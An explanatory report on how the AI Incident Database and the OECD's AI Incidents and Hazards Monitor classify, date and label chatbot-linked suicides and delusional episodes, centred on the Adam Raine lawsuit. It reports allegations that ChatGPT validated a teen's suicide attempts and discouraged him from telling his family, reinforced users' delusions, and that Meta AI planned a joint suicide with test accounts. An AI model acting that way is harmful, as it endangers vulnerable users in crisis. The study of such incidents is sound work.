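# How AI incident databases classify and verify chatbot mental-health harms

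## What the databases are and what they mean by an incident

AI incident databases are public collections of cases in which an AI system has, or may have, harmed somebody. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes mandatory reporting laws for such cases as narrow and fragmented, so the databases rely mostly on news coverage. The databases include suicides, psychotic episodes and other breakdowns that families, journalists or courts have linked to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

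One of these cases is the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT, in which he had confided for months, gave him details about suicide methods, validated his attempts and at times discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), the company argues that Adam misused the product and that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him to seek help. Sources also differ on the timeline. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* has him confiding in the chatbot from early 2024, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) puts the start of his use in late 2024.

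Human editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID), which has only that one entry for his death. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which finds and labels cases automatically. Several AIM entries mention the death. The first dates from the week of the lawsuit, and another from April 2026, when Maria Raine was campaigning for a law on chatbot safety.

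### The harms at stake

Suicide is intentionally ending one's own life. Self-harm is deliberately injuring one's own body, with or without intending to die. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations, disordered thinking or delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly against the evidence. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists AIID's Incident 1569 among the additions of summer 2026. In that incident, a ChatGPT model allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide.

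Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so heavily that other relationships or daily life suffer. It seldom makes the news on its own, and the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025) groups it with deaths and delusional thinking in one entry. Violence by a deluded user means an attack on someone else by a person acting on false beliefs that a chatbot allegedly encouraged. In the best-known example, a technology executive in Connecticut killed his mother and himself. The OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025) describes ChatGPT as having helped confirm his paranoia.

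Any of these harms counts as chatbot-linked when someone has publicly connected it to chatbot use, whether or not anyone has shown that the chatbot caused it.

The press often calls the delusional cases "AI psychosis", but this is not a diagnosis in DSM-5-TR or ICD-11, the two manuals clinicians use to diagnose mental disorders. A person described this way may have had a psychotic illness before using a chatbot, may be in a manic episode, or may have one fixed false belief and no other symptom. Some researchers prefer "AI-induced delusional spirals", a phrase that *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) quotes from an interview study of nine people. This phrase describes the symptom more exactly, but calling the delusions "induced" asserts that AI caused them.

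### Who keeps the records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Its *Contact and Follow* page calls the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, the project's "steward". Daniel Atherton is the lead editor. Outsiders submit most of the material, and the editors decide what becomes an entry and write its title and description. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, calls AIID a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, which is accurate about the submissions but omits the editors' role.

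AIM is younger and much larger. The OECD formalised an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023, and the monitor went public that November. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* credits the expert group with starting and developing it, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The monitor's front page labels it an "automated media discourse monitor", a useful warning that AIM primarily tracks what news outlets publish.

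In their 2026 comparison, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in AIID and 9,218 in AIM, about six times as many. AIM also had 5,312 hazards. Both databases have grown since. In November 2026, AIM's front page listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. AIID's highest incident number was 1618 at the end of July, which slightly overstates its total because editors retire a number when they merge two entries.

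Mental-health cases make up a small part of AIID's recent entries. Of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, Atherton grouped 11 under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. Several of those 11 concern people who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan an attack, with no mention of illness. He cautions that the mix of incidents in a batch partly reflects what the editors chose to research.

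Four smaller collections cover some of the same ground:

- The AIAAIC Repository, which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, gathers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Because a public controversy can earn a place there, its scope is wider than that of a list of harmful events.
- The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from AIID and uses language models to sort them under several classification schemes, as the MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains. A case that appears in both therefore has one origin, and the tracker's totals do not corroborate AIID's.
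- The Human Line Project is a Canadian organisation that Etienne Brisson founded after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, and by June 2026 it had collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals from 31 countries, according to Mills Rodrigo. People send in their own stories and chat logs, so the collection reaches cases that no newspaper covered, but it over-represents those who know of the project and want to be heard.
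- Wikipedia's list of deaths linked to chatbots is the work of volunteer editors, who cite published sources for each case. It covers deaths only, so a psychosis that ended in a hospital ward falls outside it.

### Reports, entries and the two definitions

In AIID's usage, a report is one source document about a case, such as a news article, a court filing or a company statement. An entry, which AIID numbers and calls an incident ID, is the record to which editors attach reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes a report as evidence and an incident ID as the database's own short account of the event. A second article about the same event should therefore add a report but not a new entry.

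Incident 1192 had eight reports in July 2026, but fewer than eight independent accounts of the death. The reports include the New York Times article that first told the story, a Wall Street Journal piece on the parents' amended complaint, and OpenAI's own statement on mental-health litigation. The same BBC article appears twice, from the broadcaster's two web addresses, and a Washington Post article opens with a different family's daughter. AIM also groups articles into single entries. Its first entry on the case, the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), includes more than thirty articles, most of them in Spanish.

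The databases differ in what they call an incident. AIID defines the term in its editorial guide. The OECD uses the definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper that OECD member governments discussed for more than a year.

| | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated" | An event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm |
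| Mental harm | Counts, as psychological harm | Counts, as harm to health |
| Near miss | Incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Hazard |
| Risk with no event yet | Issue | Hazard |

The OECD defines a hazard as an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to one of the harms on its list. AIID defines an issue as a risk or concern that nobody has yet tied to a specific harmful event, so the two categories overlap only partly. Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues tested commercial chatbots with simulated mental-health scenarios. Mills Rodrigo reports that the chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts only 80 per cent of the time. No real patient took part, so the finding would be an issue in AIID, and AIM could label the news of it a hazard.

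The two databases differ more sharply on near misses. Suppose a user leaves a long conversation with a chatbot intending to kill himself, and his sister comes home and stops him. AIID's editors would treat this as an incident because someone independent of the system prevented the harm. If the chatbot had recognised the danger and steered him to help, they would usually not count it as a near harm, because a built-in safeguard had worked. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. But they also count harm to mental health as harm to health, so if the conversations had already made the man mentally ill, the OECD would class the case as an incident too. The OECD classification therefore depends largely on whether a news story mentions his state of mind.

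### One suicide under both definitions

The Raine case qualifies under either definition, yet the two databases end up asserting different things about it.

AIID's definition has two hedges. "Alleged" reflects what Atherton and McGregor call the guide's governing principle: the database records publicly documented allegations without ruling on every factual claim. "Implicated" means that the system played an important part in the chain of events, though not necessarily the only or largest part. To judge this, the guide gives editors a but-for question: without the system's action, output or omission, would this specific harm probably have happened in much the same way? Under the guide, a system can be implicated even if no one has proved a technical defect or an unlawful act by the developer.

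The but-for question is harder to answer for a suicide than for a car crash. Someone who tells a chatbot that he wants to die is already in danger, and no outsider can know what would have happened without the chatbot. AIID's editors do not have to settle the matter, because they can record that the parents claim a causal link and cite the source of the claim. The wording of Incident 1192 follows this policy closely. According to its title, the boy "allegedly" received guidance from ChatGPT "before" his death, which gives the order of events without asserting a cause. The description is slightly too cautious in stating that he "reportedly" died by suicide, since the death itself is not in dispute.

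The OECD's definition has no term for an allegation, so labeling an event an "incident" in AIM means that the use of an AI system led to harm. In AIM's August 2025 entry, an explanation written by a language model first notes that the lawsuit "alleges" ChatGPT contributed, then concludes that the system's use "has directly or indirectly led to" harm. The OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), an April entry prompted by a proposed law and not by any court's finding, drops the hedge and states that the chatbot's use "directly led to" the suicide.

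The OECD's definition is not necessarily stricter than AIID's, because "indirectly" could cover a system that made a small contribution far back in the chain. The two definitions may admit similar cases; Sean McGregor, who co-wrote AIID's guide, also gave feedback on the OECD's paper. They differ in what a reader may infer from an entry. An AIID entry means that someone has publicly alleged that a chatbot played a part in a death, while an AIM entry, read literally, means that the chatbot did play a part, which AIM's method cannot establish. The OECD's purpose probably explains the wording. Perset and Aranda wrote their definition to support a common framework for reporting incidents and modelled it partly on the draft EU AI Act, under which companies report to regulators. A company or a regulator can investigate before deciding that a system led to harm, but AIM has only the news articles.

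The paper also defines a "serious AI incident", and the first harm it lists is the death of a person. AIM's August 2025 entry records the type of harm as "Physical (death)" but the severity as "AI incident" rather than "serious AI incident".

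## How the AI Incident Database turns a report into an entry

AIID's editors first save a source as a report, then use it to write a new entry or update an existing one. Atherton and McGregor describe this procedure in Version 2 of their editorial guide, dated 1 October 2026. Version 2 keeps several earlier rules, but the entry on Adam Raine, Incident 1192, predates it by more than a year. The entry can therefore show how well earlier practice fits the current rules, but not the results of applying them.

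### Who submits the reports

Anyone can send AIID a report. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions in 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts.

The average doesn't show how much one person contributes. eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) reports that Atherton, the lead editor, had 825 submissions on a June 2026 leaderboard, followed by "Anonymous" with 157. The leaderboard seems to count incidents rather than reports, so its figures aren't comparable with the 5,866. By that count, Atherton submitted more than half of the incidents in the database.

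Most contributors happen to read an article about an incident and send it in, according to correspondence that Mengesha and colleagues cite. Some also set up keyword alerts, run searches, or use language models and Google Translate to cover other languages. When contributors rely on chance reading, a mental-health case reaches an editor only if someone publishes it and one of the fairly few people who know about AIID reads and submits it. A suicide that only a local newspaper in Brazil covered could meet every inclusion rule and still never be submitted, so the lack of an entry is weak evidence that nothing happened.

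Some of the people who judge cases also submit them. Atherton, Lam and colleagues (2023) reported in *Editor's Story* that half of the active editors held their positions because they had submitted many good incidents. Atherton is the only editor listed on the Raine entry.

### Submission and the search for an existing entry

The submission form asks for the source's web address, title, author, publication date and full text. The submitter also marks the source as an incident or an issue. Editors may remove advertisements, menus and cookie notices, but they may not paraphrase or tidy the story, because the text serves as evidence. The AI Incident Database's copy of the BBC's *Parents of teenager who took his own life sue OpenAI* (2025) still has the warning about distressing details and the helpline information at the end. New submissions go into a queue, and the database's *Apps and Summaries*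 page links to it.

Before creating an entry, an editor must check whether AIID already has one for the event. Atherton and McGregor recommend searching the numbered list of incidents, the pages for the people and companies involved, and then alternate spellings, case names, locations and distinctive phrases. If the event already has an entry, the new source becomes another report on it. If the event is new, the incident number stays blank. An editor who can't tell should keep the report and ask for a second opinion.

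Matching a report to the right incident takes some reading, as the BBC story shows. It is mainly about Adam Raine, but it also mentions Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. Her mother, the writer Laura Reiley, had described the conversations in a New York Times essay the week before. AIID has a separate entry for Rottenberg's death, Incident 1190. A search for "ChatGPT" and "suicide" would turn up both entries, but the editors attached the BBC story only to Raine's.

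The AI Incident Database's automatic matching is little help on the Raine page. The software picked out three incidents with similar wording: a licence-plate reader that gave a false alert, a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall, and a computer program that dismissed an employee. An editor chose the one useful comparison, the death of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan whose parents have also sued OpenAI.

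Later lawsuits, official findings and company statements count as further reports. Incident 1192 once had six reports and now has nine. The additions include Misaligned Mag's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025), an essay on the Raines' complaint. Editors can also attach one report to several entries. For example, a New York Times investigation of ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality appears under both Incident 1192 and Incident 1253, so adding up the reports on those entries counts the article twice.

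### The five-question test

When a report describes an event that isn't yet in AIID, editors ask five questions. Was there a specific event, or a traceable series of them? Can they identify an AI system, even if they don't know the exact model? Did the system help to produce the harm? Was there actual harm or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience? And does at least one source support the essential facts? A single source can be enough, as in Shamblin's entry, which relies on one CNN article.

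A source that fails the test may still qualify as an issue. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this second category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because the review queue had filled up with reports that showed a danger but no harmful event. At least nine concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, and editors were holding these until a source documented a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. The distinction comes from computer security, which separates a flaw in a piece of software from the exposure of a particular server.

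Atherton and McGregor add that a harmful chatbot reply is not an incident merely because it is false or offensive. Editors should look for additional factors such as a user's reliance on the reply, repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury or a credible chain of events leading towards harm. Atherton and McGregor's advice on chatbots doesn't mention suicide.

Three entries from 2025 show how the test works on different kinds of source. Incident 1192 concerns the suicide of a named person. Incident 1200 concerns a safety test in which the advocacy group Common Sense Media and clinicians from Stanford used teen accounts to try out Meta's chatbot. Incident 1253 concerns OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence.

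| Question | Raine's death (1192) | Test of Meta AI (1200) | OpenAI's estimate (1253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific event? | Yes, a death on a known date | A series of test conversations | No, a weekly estimate |
| Identifiable system? | ChatGPT, running GPT-4o | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
| System helped produce the harm? | The parents allege it | It produced the replies, but no known harm followed | The estimate doesn't address this |
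| Harm or near harm? | Death | No identified user harmed | Signs of crisis, whatever their cause |
| Adequate source? | News reports on the lawsuit and chat logs | The testers' findings and a journalist's own test | The company's disclosure |
| Result under Version 2 | Incident | Probably an issue | Probably an issue |
| What AIID did | Incident | Incident | Incident |

The Washington Post's *Instagram’s chatbot helped teen accounts plan suicide* (2025) describes a conversation from the test of Meta AI in which the bot planned a joint suicide and then brought it up again in later chats. The guide's default is that errors confined to testing are not incidents. In a note on Incident 1200, the editor justifies the exception by saying that testers saw the behaviour in "production systems accessible to adolescents". The editor also acknowledges that nobody had confirmed harm to an identified user,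 and classes the replies as alleged near harms.

This defence is weak under Version 2. The testers were looking for unsafe replies, and there is no sign that any of them was in danger, so there was no harm for an outside factor to prevent. Real teenagers use the same chatbot, which makes future harm more likely, but the issue category is meant for risks of future harm. The AI Incident Database still tags minors, adolescents and Instagram users as harmed parties in this entry.

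OpenAI's estimate fits the definition less well. Atherton and McGregor want aggregate studies filed as issues when they report a pattern without identifying individual cases. The estimate also includes people who may have been in crisis before they opened ChatGPT. The best argument for treating it as an incident is that the description of Incident 1253 also draws on a WIRED article, which reports that some users were hospitalised, got divorced or died after long conversations with the chatbot. But those are separate events, and each could have its own entry if a source gave enough detail. The page has no editor's note explaining why the estimate was filed as an incident.

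Neither entry is unusual. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm and found 12 full matches for 2025: six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite entries.

Editors have room to make such choices. Atherton and McGregor describe the exclusions as presumptions, and a source on the excluded list can still qualify if it documents a concrete event that meets the causal and harm tests. Editors may also depart from any rule when following it strictly would make an entry less accurate, legible or fair to the evidence. Khoa Lam, then a senior editor, said in 2023 that deciding whether something was an incident was the most important challenge of the job.

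How much harm is required is also a matter of judgement. The guide requires a documented adverse consequence that matters beyond the malfunction itself. A death meets this standard, but emotional dependence often doesn't. Suppose a woman talks to a companion chatbot for six hours a night and gradually stops seeing her friends. This might count as "repeated harmful interaction", but an editor would still have to identify a specific event or a traceable series of events. A hospital admission would qualify. Without one, the editor would probably classify her case as an issue or leave it out of the database.

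### The baseline report, the title and the description

Once editors decide to create an entry, they choose a baseline report, the source they use to establish the event. Atherton and McGregor prefer a public primary document, such as a court filing or an official investigation, if ordinary readers can find and understand it. Their second choice is an independent report with clear sourcing. Among equally good sources, editors should choose the earliest one that isn't behind a paywall.

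The Raine entry doesn't follow this order very closely. Its first listed report is a New York Times article, and the parents' complaint isn't among the first eight, although it is public. The closest substitute is the Misaligned Mag essay, which quotes the complaint with page numbers. An editor starting today would probably use the complaint or a free news story about it.

The title should be short, in the past tense, and clear to someone who has never heard of the case. Atherton and McGregor suggest starting with the system or company, then a word such as "allegedly", then the harmful event. Shamblin's entry fits this pattern: "ChatGPT Allegedly Encouraged 23-Year-Old Texas User's Suicide During Extended Conversations". Raine's title starts with "16-Year-Old" instead and gives no location. Both titles leave out the person's name, which appears in the description.

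A description should be one neutral paragraph of about 500 characters that covers the event, the AI system's role, the harm and any important immediate response. The description in the Raine entry has about 490 characters. Its last sentence covers the lawsuit, and later news hasn't lengthened it. When the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on discussing suicide, editors attached the Wall Street Journal's report but didn't change the description. Under the guide, editors rewrite a description only if new information changes the essential event, harm or mechanism. As a result, the description includes the parents' allegations but not OpenAI's denial of responsibility.

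### Why the entry carries the date of death

AIID gives each incident one date. Atherton and McGregor rank the options, and editors should use the highest one that the evidence supports:

1. The date of the harmful event
2. The date of the first harm in an ongoing episode
3. The earliest identifiable event in a bounded series
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. The date of the first public report of harm
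6. The publication date of the baseline report

AIID dates an incident by when the harm occurred, and uses the date of a lawsuit only when nobody can establish when that was. The entry for Adam Raine is therefore dated 11 April 2025, the day he died. His parents sued 137 days later, and AIID added the case the day the lawsuit made the news.

The only other reasonable choice was to treat the whole period as an ongoing episode and date the incident to March. According to the editor's note, Raine had reportedly made earlier suicide attempts that month, and his conversations about suicidal thoughts allegedly went back to January. Researchers who prefer these earlier dates can find them in the note. It also gives the dates of the death and the lawsuit, and records that AIID added the case on the day the parents sued. Such notes are optional, and editors often use them to explain why an event was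 added to the database long after it happened.

The note is less exact about when Raine started using ChatGPT, giving only late 2024. The BBC article attached to the same entry, citing the lawsuit, gives September 2024, when he was using it for schoolwork. Misaligned Mag, also working from the complaint, dates the more personal conversations to late autumn. The note gives only the start of use, so it doesn't distinguish the schoolwork from the later personal conversations.

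AIID doesn't always date the other suicides by the day of death. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1259* (2025) dates Shamblin's case to 25 July 2025, the day he died, although AIID created the entry on 8 November, after his parents had sued. Sophie Rottenberg's entry is dated 18 August 2025, the week of her mother's essay, although she had died earlier that year. Incident 1253 is dated to the day OpenAI published its estimate.

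A chart of these entries by incident date would therefore mix dates of death with dates of publication. It would also undercount the most recent months, because cases can take months to reach the database. Raine's took 137 days and Shamblin's took 106.

### Developer, deployer, harmed party and system

Four fields record who and what took part in an incident. The developer built or supplied the AI system. The deployer operated it or intentionally used it in the setting where the harm occurred. The harmed party suffered the harm or nearly did, and the implicated system is the technology involved. All four fields draw on one shared list of names and categories, so an editor can easily put a name in the wrong field.

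In July 2026, for example, the Raine entry wrongly listed GPT-4o and ChatGPT beside OpenAI as developers and deployers. The AI Incident Database's *Adam Raine* page, which now shows the entry with nine reports, lists OpenAI as the only developer and deployer and the two products only as implicated systems. Atherton and McGregor give this kind of correction high priority.

A harder problem to fix is that the deployer field can include the victim, because its definition covers anyone who intentionally used a system. AIID lists Zane Shamblin as both a deployer of ChatGPT and a person it harmed. Adam Raine used the same product in much the same way, but his entry names only OpenAI as deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares incidents with companies' disclosures, points to another entry in which AIID lists hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose system they had exploited.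 The study counts only organisations as providers or deployers. Without a similar restriction, a researcher using AIID's deployer field could end up comparing OpenAI with a user who died.

For harmed parties, editors start with the narrowest accurate group and add a named person if the name makes the entry more useful. Raine's entry has nine tags:

- Two are specific to the case: Adam Raine and the family of Adam Raine.
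- Three describe vulnerability or age: minors, emotionally vulnerable individuals and vulnerable chatbot users.
- Two cover users in general: ChatGPT users and chatbot users.
- Two cover users with suicidal thoughts: ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation and chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation.

The broad tags help people find related cases. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation* page connects at least seven entries, including those for Raine, Rottenberg and Shamblin, a complaint from a user who wrote a suicide letter with ChatGPT and survived, and OpenAI's estimate. The tags are not findings, however. Raine's entry lists "Chatbot users" as a harmed party because he was one, and no source attached to the entry shows that his conversations harmed chatbot users as a whole. The number of entries under a tag is also not a count of victims, since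 one of the seven covers hundreds of thousands of people.

### Names and automated tools

Raine was a minor, and many people in these cases are mentally ill or otherwise vulnerable. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop and consult the detailed guidance when an entry may name such a person. That guidance gives a general rule but no separate one for minors or people in a mental-health crisis. The general rule favours anonymity when a source identifies someone only incidentally and the name adds nothing. An elderly victim of a phone scam, for example, should appear only as a member of a group. Naming is more appropriate for someone who is central to the event or has chosen to speak publicly as a plaintiff, campaigner or whistleblower.

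Adam Raine's name passes this test because the case is about his death and his parents made it public. But they made that choice for him, and the general rule gives little guidance when a family disagrees about publicity or a teenager survives. Atherton and McGregor suggest using the editor's note to explain a decision to name a harmed person. The editor's note on Raine's entry, written before Version 2, covers only the timeline. Atherton and McGregor also ask researchers not to identify private individuals merely because AIID or one of its sources names them.

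Software helps with some of the editing. The submission form can fetch an article's text, and another tool suggests pairs of names that may refer to the same person or organisation. Editors must treat the fetched text as a draft and compare it with the original. They must also open the source behind any quotation, date or web address that an AI tool supplies, and they can't rely on a tool to establish that AIID lacks an entry for a case. Name matches need particular care because editors ordinarily can't undo a merge of two names. Software also assigned the risk categories on Raine's page, which are labelled "Machine-Classified".

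## How the OECD monitor finds and labels incidents automatically

In AIM, software does most of what editors do in AIID. It finds the news, decides whether a story describes an incident, writes the title and summary, and checks whether AIM already has the case. None of the five steps on the OECD's methodology page requires a person to read an article. AIM also doesn't depend on anyone submitting a case, so a suicide covered only by a local newspaper in Brazil is more likely to appear in AIM than in AIID.

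### From the day's news to a list of events

The articles come from Event Registry, a global news monitoring platform that groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it with the concepts involved. AIM retrieves only events with AI-related tags, such as artificial intelligence, machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car or facial recognition. A report on a suicide that mentions ChatGPT once, near the end, might not get any of these tags, and no later step would recover it.

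An event in this sense is a piece of news, which may come well after the harm. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, the event was the lawsuit rather than his death. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, AIM also dates a record by when the news was published, so it lists his death under August, while AIID lists it under April.

The OECD gives different figures for the amount of news its monitor draws on. The methodology page gives more than 150,000 articles a day, while the launch announcement gives 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day. An older technical note, *Event Registry data*, gives 150,000 articles a day in English, which might explain the difference if the rest of the million stories are in other languages.

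The number of new entries each day is also unclear. According to the methodology page, Event Registry supplies an estimated 1,000 AI-related events a day. The page's summary table lists around 10 of these as becoming incidents or hazards, but a note below the table gives an average of 30. The front page of the OECD's *AIM* showed about 15,346 incidents and hazards in late May 2026 and about 18,935 by November, a gain of roughly 20 a day. Even at 30 a day, the software would discard 97 per cent of the events it examines.

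### Two models and a vote

Event Registry supplies a summary of each event. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the summary and removes events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. GPT-4o, a larger model, then labels the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated. An event that the small model wrongly removes never reaches the larger one.

The same two models then label each article in the event using the article's content. These labels can change the event's label. In the OECD's example, the software first labels an event an incident from its summary. It then labels one of the event's three articles an incident and the other two hazards. The event takes the most common label among its articles, so it becomes a hazard. If no article is an incident or a hazard, AIM leaves the event out.

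Voting helps correct occasional errors. If the models mislabelled one article in ten at random, they would mislabel at least two articles out of three less than 3 per cent of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be random, because the same models process all the articles and many newspapers print the same agency story. A mistake about one version will probably recur in the others, and each reprint counts as a separate vote. The OECD also doesn't explain how AIM breaks a tie.

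The models also label some articles "Complementary Information", a category the methodology page doesn't mention, which covers follow-up news such as a company's response to an earlier harm. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms Among Minors, Prompting Industry Response* (2025) includes a Nicaraguan article labeled this way, about OpenAI's safety improvements. In the OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), one article is labeled complementary information and another is labeled a hazard.

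It isn't clear whether articles labelled complementary count in the vote. Suppose an event has five articles, one labelled an incident and four labelled complementary. If only incident and hazard labels count, the single incident article makes the event an incident, but if every label counts, the event would presumably not enter AIM.

### Stories about new laws

News about chatbot bills is hard to label because it often mentions someone who died. The OECD's April 2026 entry on Adam Raine arose from his mother's campaign for a California law. According to its generated explanation, the proposed law is complementary information, but the event is an incident because of the death. *AI Chatbot Implicated in Suicide Prompts Canadian Regulatory Response* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced after a lawsuit linked a suicide to ChatGPT. The explanation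 in *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026) is that the article focuses mainly on the harm and only partly on the parents' campaign.

The models can also produce the opposite result. AIM's first entry on the Raine case includes a La Nacion article about changes that OpenAI announced after the lawsuit. The OECD's explanation for that article describes the suicide as background and the prevention of future harm as the main subject.

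These explanations depend on what an article is mainly about, but the OECD defines an incident by whether an AI system led to harm. A bill can't meet that definition. The death that prompted it can count as an incident, but AIM may already have an entry for that death.

A small difference in news coverage could therefore change the result. Suppose a state senate votes on a bill to restrict companion chatbots and three newspapers report it. The first article starts with a mother's account of her son's suicide, and the models label it an incident. The second is about the risks the bill should prevent and mentions the son only in passing, so they label it a hazard. The third article breaks the tie, so AIM adds an incident if that article starts with the mother and a hazard if it starts with the risks, even though the bill and the death are the same.

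### The generated fields

A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and the other fields when AIM adds the entry. It uses three articles from different outlets, which AIM chooses by ranking outlets within their own countries to balance popularity against geographical fairness. The methodology page describes no later update, so if a court dismissed the lawsuit behind an entry, the old summary would presumably stay.

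The two AIM entries on Adam Raine show how much the fields can vary for one death:

| Field | Lawsuit entry, August 2025 | Legislation entry, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles | Safety; robustness and digital security; human wellbeing; respect of human rights; accountability | Safety; accountability |
| Industries | Consumer services; healthcare, drugs and biotechnology | Media, social platforms and marketing |
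| Affected stakeholders | Children | Children; consumers |
| Harm types | Physical (death); psychological | Physical (death); psychological |
| AI system task | Chatbots; content generation | Chatbots; content generation |

The "AI principles" field shows which of the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI the case puts at stake. It is understandable that the two entries differ there, since the model worked from different articles. The industry labels, healthcare in August and social media in April, are harder to justify because ChatGPT did not change industries between those dates. A researcher who filtered AIM for healthcare cases would find only the August entry. Both entries list the same harm types and system task, so those fields look like a better way to search for chatbot-linked deaths.

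The summaries also differ in tone. The August summary attributes the claims about ChatGPT to the parents' lawsuit and adds that OpenAI expressed condolences and planned stronger safety measures. The April summary presents the claims as facts and mentions neither a lawsuit nor OpenAI's denial.

Each entry also has a generated answer to the question "Why's our monitor labelling this an incident or hazard?" The answer for the August entry goes from the lawsuit's allegation to a finding of harm. It matches, word for word, the explanation for one article in the entry, from the Mexican outlet Quadratín Michoacán, which AIM seems to have reused for the whole entry.

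The explanations for the other articles make causal claims of different strengths. Prensa Libre and TVN ran stories under the same headline, but in the Prensa Libre explanation ChatGPT's use "is alleged to have directly led to" harm, while the TVN explanation treats the direct link as established. Some explanations attribute the harm to a malfunction, and others mention only the use of the system. A reader could therefore cite this one AIM entry for several positions on whether ChatGPT caused the death.

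OpenAI's models are labelling news about lawsuits against OpenAI, and GPT-4o was also the model behind the version of ChatGPT that Raine used. There is no sign that using OpenAI's models for labelling helped the company. The software labelled at least 32 articles in the August entry as incidents, and many of its explanations are more definite than the parents' allegations.

### Grouping similar events

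In the last step, AIM checks whether a new event belongs with an existing entry. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AIM compares the lists using cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists. The top of the fraction multiplies them number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by their lengths so that only their direction matters. A value of 1 means the lists point the same way, which suggests that the summaries mean nearly the same thing. A value near 0 suggests they have little in common.

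AIM picks the ten existing summaries with the highest scores and uses o3-mini to check whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

The model's judgement is necessary because separate suicides can produce very similar summaries. For example, a summary of the lawsuit over Zane Shamblin's death would probably score high against the Raine entry, so a similarity score alone might merge the two deaths. AIM could also split one death into separate events, which is more likely when coverage appears after the four days in which it adds articles to an event.

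### What changed in November 2024

AIM has used this method since November 2024. Before then, it relied on RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that developers train for one narrow task. The software marked two names in a sentence, such as "Tesla" and "Autopilot", and the model estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. The training data consisted of 766 examples of incidents and 996 deliberately difficult examples of other news. A related model then used that sentence and the next two to classify the type of harm.

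The OECD's technical note shows that the old categories were different too:

| | Before November 2024 | Since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the label | A sentence | The event summary, then each article |
| Harm types per entry | One | Several |
| Severity | Death, serious injury, non-physical harm or hazard | "AI incident" or "AI hazard" on the May 2026 front page |
| Published accuracy | 89% precision, 90% recall | None found |

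Under the old rules, a chatbot-linked suicide could count as physical or psychological harm, but not both. The definition of an incident was also broader and included unexpected events that caused only potential harm or departed from a system's expected performance. Comparisons between AIM's 2023 and 2025 entries are therefore unreliable unless the OECD has relabelled the older ones.

It is unclear whether the relabelling is finished. The methodology page described it as under way in September 2025, and the wording was the same in December 2026. AIM's totals suggest that much of it is done. In *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024), researchers in Slovenia who helped to build the monitor, reported 12,883 incidents and hazards at the end of August 2024. Even at ten new entries a day from November 2024, AIM should have had about 18,000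 by April 2026. Mengesha and colleagues, whose paper dates from that month, counted only 14,530. Several thousand older entries have probably disappeared, because either the new models rejected them or AIM merged them.

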